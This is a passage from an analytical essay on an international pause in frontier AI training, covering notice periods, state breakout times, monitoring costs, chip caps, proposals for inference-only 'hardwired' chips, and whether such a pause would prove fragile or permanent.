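If a state trains in secret, a longer notice period helps it rather than its rival. The cheat gives no notice, while the rival must first discover the violation, which takes D months, and then give N months' notice. The cheat's lead is therefore D + N + b − a, and each month of notice adds a month to it. With equal breakout times, twelve months' notice and a violation discovered after six months, the honest state is 18 months behind. It could cut this to about nine months by suspending the treaty for material breach, with the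 Vienna Convention's usual three-month wait, or to six if it could claim special urgency. A treaty with a long notice period therefore also needs a quick route to suspension.

Gan models how long a pause can last under the threat of a secret breakout. In the example, a follower six months behind the leader needs 12 months to catch up once the leader stops, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. The follower's computing capacity grows during the pause, so it could secretly reach the frozen frontier in less and less time, and by month 24 it would need only 5.74 months. This leaves the leader less time to react, so deterring a breakout takes more monitoring. After 18.9 months in the example, the monitoring costs more than a country gains from the pause.

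| Change to the example | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both sides do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

Gan acknowledges that these figures come from an illustrative scenario with assumed values for what each government gains and loses, so the exact months deserve little weight. The mechanism is more persuasive because it requires only that chip stocks grow and that rivals cannot fully observe each other, and both are true now. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause, far longer than any period in the table.

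Unequal stocks of chips can be the largest factor in the calculation. If the country leaving has 200,000 chips and its rival has 20,000, their breakout times differ by 651 days, and a two-week delay in responding matters little. These chip counts aren't estimates of any country's stock, but the United States does have an advantage. Fithian says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. In November 2026, the United States also began requiring data centres to obtain a licence before renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026).

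Chinese AI models lag American ones by less than the difference in chips might suggest. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow American ones so closely. An American pause would leave them without new work to follow.

An American government might accept the risk of a pause because it expects its advantage in chips to protect it if the treaty failed. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing capacity as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. For China, though, the same advantage means that an American withdrawal would open a lead it could not close for a long time, whatever the notice period. China might well refuse to sign on those terms, or sign and secretly prepare for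 a withdrawal.

### Capping, removing or no longer making chips

A treaty can hold back training in several ways, and a departing state could undo some much faster than others. The times below are rough judgments for a state that had 200,000 chips when the pause began.

| Form of pause | What the state must do before a large run | Wait once its notice has run out |
|---|---|---|
| Training cap, chips left in place | Take chips off other work | 72 days or less |
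| Chips removed or destroyed | Obtain and install new ones | Months if factories still make them, years if not |
| No new training-capable chips | Reuse old chips at first, restart production later | 72 days or less at first, probably years once the old chips are gone |

The simplest option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary halt to improving frontier models, which governments could enforce by making companies use all their computing capacity for inference (running finished models). The rule changes no hardware, so a government could lift it by instructing the operators. *Article VII* of the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies treaty, on the MIRI website, goes a little further. Inspectors could have chips switched off when they could not reliably check what the chips were doing, or limit the speed of the connections between them. Large training runs need fast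 connections, so a departing state would have to restore them before starting one.

*AI breakout time*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, proposes designing a pause around breakout time. The proposal follows the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, whose negotiators aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough fissile material for a bomb. The training formula shows how many chips a similar goal for AI would allow. If a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP has to take at least a year, a state can keep just under 40,000 chips of H100 speed. After two years of efficiency gains at the middle estimate, it can keep only about 5,000.

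Companies already use far more chips than that to serve customers, so a state could not keep both a year's breakout time and a large AI industry running on ordinary chips unless inspectors could guarantee that nobody diverted the chips. The year of warning under the Iran deal also did not last, though the LessWrong post attributes the deal's collapse to politics and not to its design, which seems fair. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began exceeding its limits the following year, and by 2022 American officials put its breakout time at weeks.

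Removing a state's chips makes a breakout much slower, as long as the state cannot order more. According to *Measured from the feed* (2026), the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025. Packaging joins the processor to this memory, which must be fast enough to keep the processor busy. New plants for either take years to build. A departing state would have to compete for this supply, though it might find plenty of idle capacity if the pause had left manufacturers with few orders.

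Few countries could replace their AI chips on their own. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists the bottlenecks: the Taiwanese company TSMC does nearly all the advanced manufacturing and dominates the packaging, three companies make the memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Even the United States would need foreign suppliers to rebuild its stock, and those suppliers' governments could block the sales. This dependence might restrain a departing superpower more than a withdrawal clause does.

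### The proposal to stop making training chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper describing a "hardwired pause" that builds on these bottlenecks. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips, which can run approved models but are impractical for training new ones. As the new chips became available, governments would phase out the older ones. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, who helped write the paper, estimate in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient.

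In Mint, they argue that large-scale training is hard to hide, though they accept that nobody may ever detect a person training a small model on one computer. To go well beyond models like Astra, a state would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to persuade the world that it was using them for something else. The most advanced lithography machines are no easier to hide, since each one travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, an earlier appeal on LessWrong, had already argued that a data centre is easy to hide but a chip factory is not.

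Some chip factories could stay open, because much of the equipment that makes AI chips also makes chips for phones. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, it is feasible to check that these factories make only chips not specialised for AI. A hardwired pause would need a more precise check, because the factories would still make permitted kinds of AI chips.

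Some inference-only chips already exist. The Toronto company Taalas has permanently etched a single model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, into a chip called the HC1. AI Central's *Hardwired* reports the company's claim that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second for each user, but nobody had published an independent test. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a competing design, confirms that the HC1 has been manufactured. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, with eight billion parameters (the numbers that training sets). At the same density, a model with a trillion parameters would fill about 125 chips. Companies have had little reason to buy chips that become obsolete with the next model, but a pause would remove that objection.

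The ten-year estimate depends heavily on efficiency gains. If the computation needed kept halving every eight months for ten years, it would fall about 33,000-fold. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft would let anyone keep unmonitored, could then match the example run in about four weeks. If it halved every 14 months, the same chips would need six and a half years. Matching a 2026 model in 2036 is less alarming than surpassing it, but a decade-long pause still needs efficiency gains to slow a great deal. *How to Catch a GPU* similarly concludes that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, but that this becomes feasible as fewer and less advanced chips are enough to matter.

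The proposal would also take effect slowly, because the old chips would still be there for the first few years. Fithian concedes that the tools for verifying what those chips do will probably take some time to become reliable. During that period, a hardwired pause would be about as easy to undo as an ordinary cap. The governments could make a breakout harder by removing old chips before replacements arrived, but that would considerably hurt everyone using AI.

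Reversing a halt in production of today's AI chips would mean rebuilding part of an industry. The HC1 uses neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. If chips like it replaced today's, the plants that supply these parts might close or convert to other work, and a state that wanted to train again would have to wait for new ones. In Gan's model, reaction times shrink as computing capacity grows, so halting production would also slow that decline. The obstacles that keep a cheat from catching up quickly would also delay a government with a good reason to resume, for example because researchers had learned how to build advanced AI safely.

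### Permanent or fragile

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, written for a 2023 debate among effective altruists, estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose open-ended restrictions delaying advanced AI by more than ten years. That would postpone any gains from better AI in medicine and other fields. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt that might last for decades, accept that it would mean giving up benefits and creating some risk of authoritarian rule.

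Some temporary bans are lifted quickly, and others last for decades. Biologists who agreed in 1974 to hold off on some experiments with recombinant DNA began lifting their moratorium within a year, once they had worked out safety rules. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and the ban was still in force fifty years later. The biologists wanted to resume and could decide among themselves what would make it safe. Under an AI pause run by governments, developers could not make that decision themselves.

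A hardwired pause might also give some companies a reason to defend it. Eichengreen and colleagues warn that the companies whose models are approved could become privileged monopolists. After ten years, those companies and the makers of their chips would have a great deal to lose from new models, and they would be well placed to argue that the danger had not passed. But the knowledge needed to make chips, including the designs, would survive a pause in production. A group of governments that agreed to resume could rebuild the plants in some years, so whether the pause became permanent would depend more on politics than on engineering.

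Others doubt that a pause would last. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that governments cannot reliably verify what AI systems are capable of and that knowledge cannot be taken back once it has spread. It cites the American order that made Anthropic suspend its most capable models in June 2026, when the company noted that rival systems could already reproduce the weakness that had prompted the order. This is a good argument against holding back one company, but a weaker one against a pause enforced by controlling chips, which governments can count. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling chips, factories and cloud services could detect and deter countries that stayed outside it.

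A pause would be easier to undo if someone had built catastrophically dangerous systems before it was agreed. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that governments would then have to monitor the use of finished models as well as the training of new ones, down to quite small groups of chips. A state leaving such an agreement could load a stored model and start using it the same day, without training anything.

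A collapse could also leave the world worse prepared than if it had never paused. After two years at the middle estimate, a state with 200,000 chips could do in 72 days a training run equivalent to eight of the original runs, and its rivals would be doing the same. People would have less time to adjust than if the same progress had come gradually. But safety researchers would also have had those two years to work. In Gan's calibration, a year of ordinary safety research cuts the later risk of catastrophe at each level of capability to roughly a third, although that figure comes from fitting the model to an assumed scenario.

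A hardwired pause is most at risk of collapsing in its early years, while the old chips remain, and the risk that it becomes permanent grows once they are gone. To help with the risk of permanence, Eichengreen and colleagues suggest a compromise in which some training-capable chips are kept in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared and transparent research. The parties could then resume together without waiting for new factories, and no state could resume alone. However, the host country could seize the preserves, and it would gain more by doing so the more chips they held.
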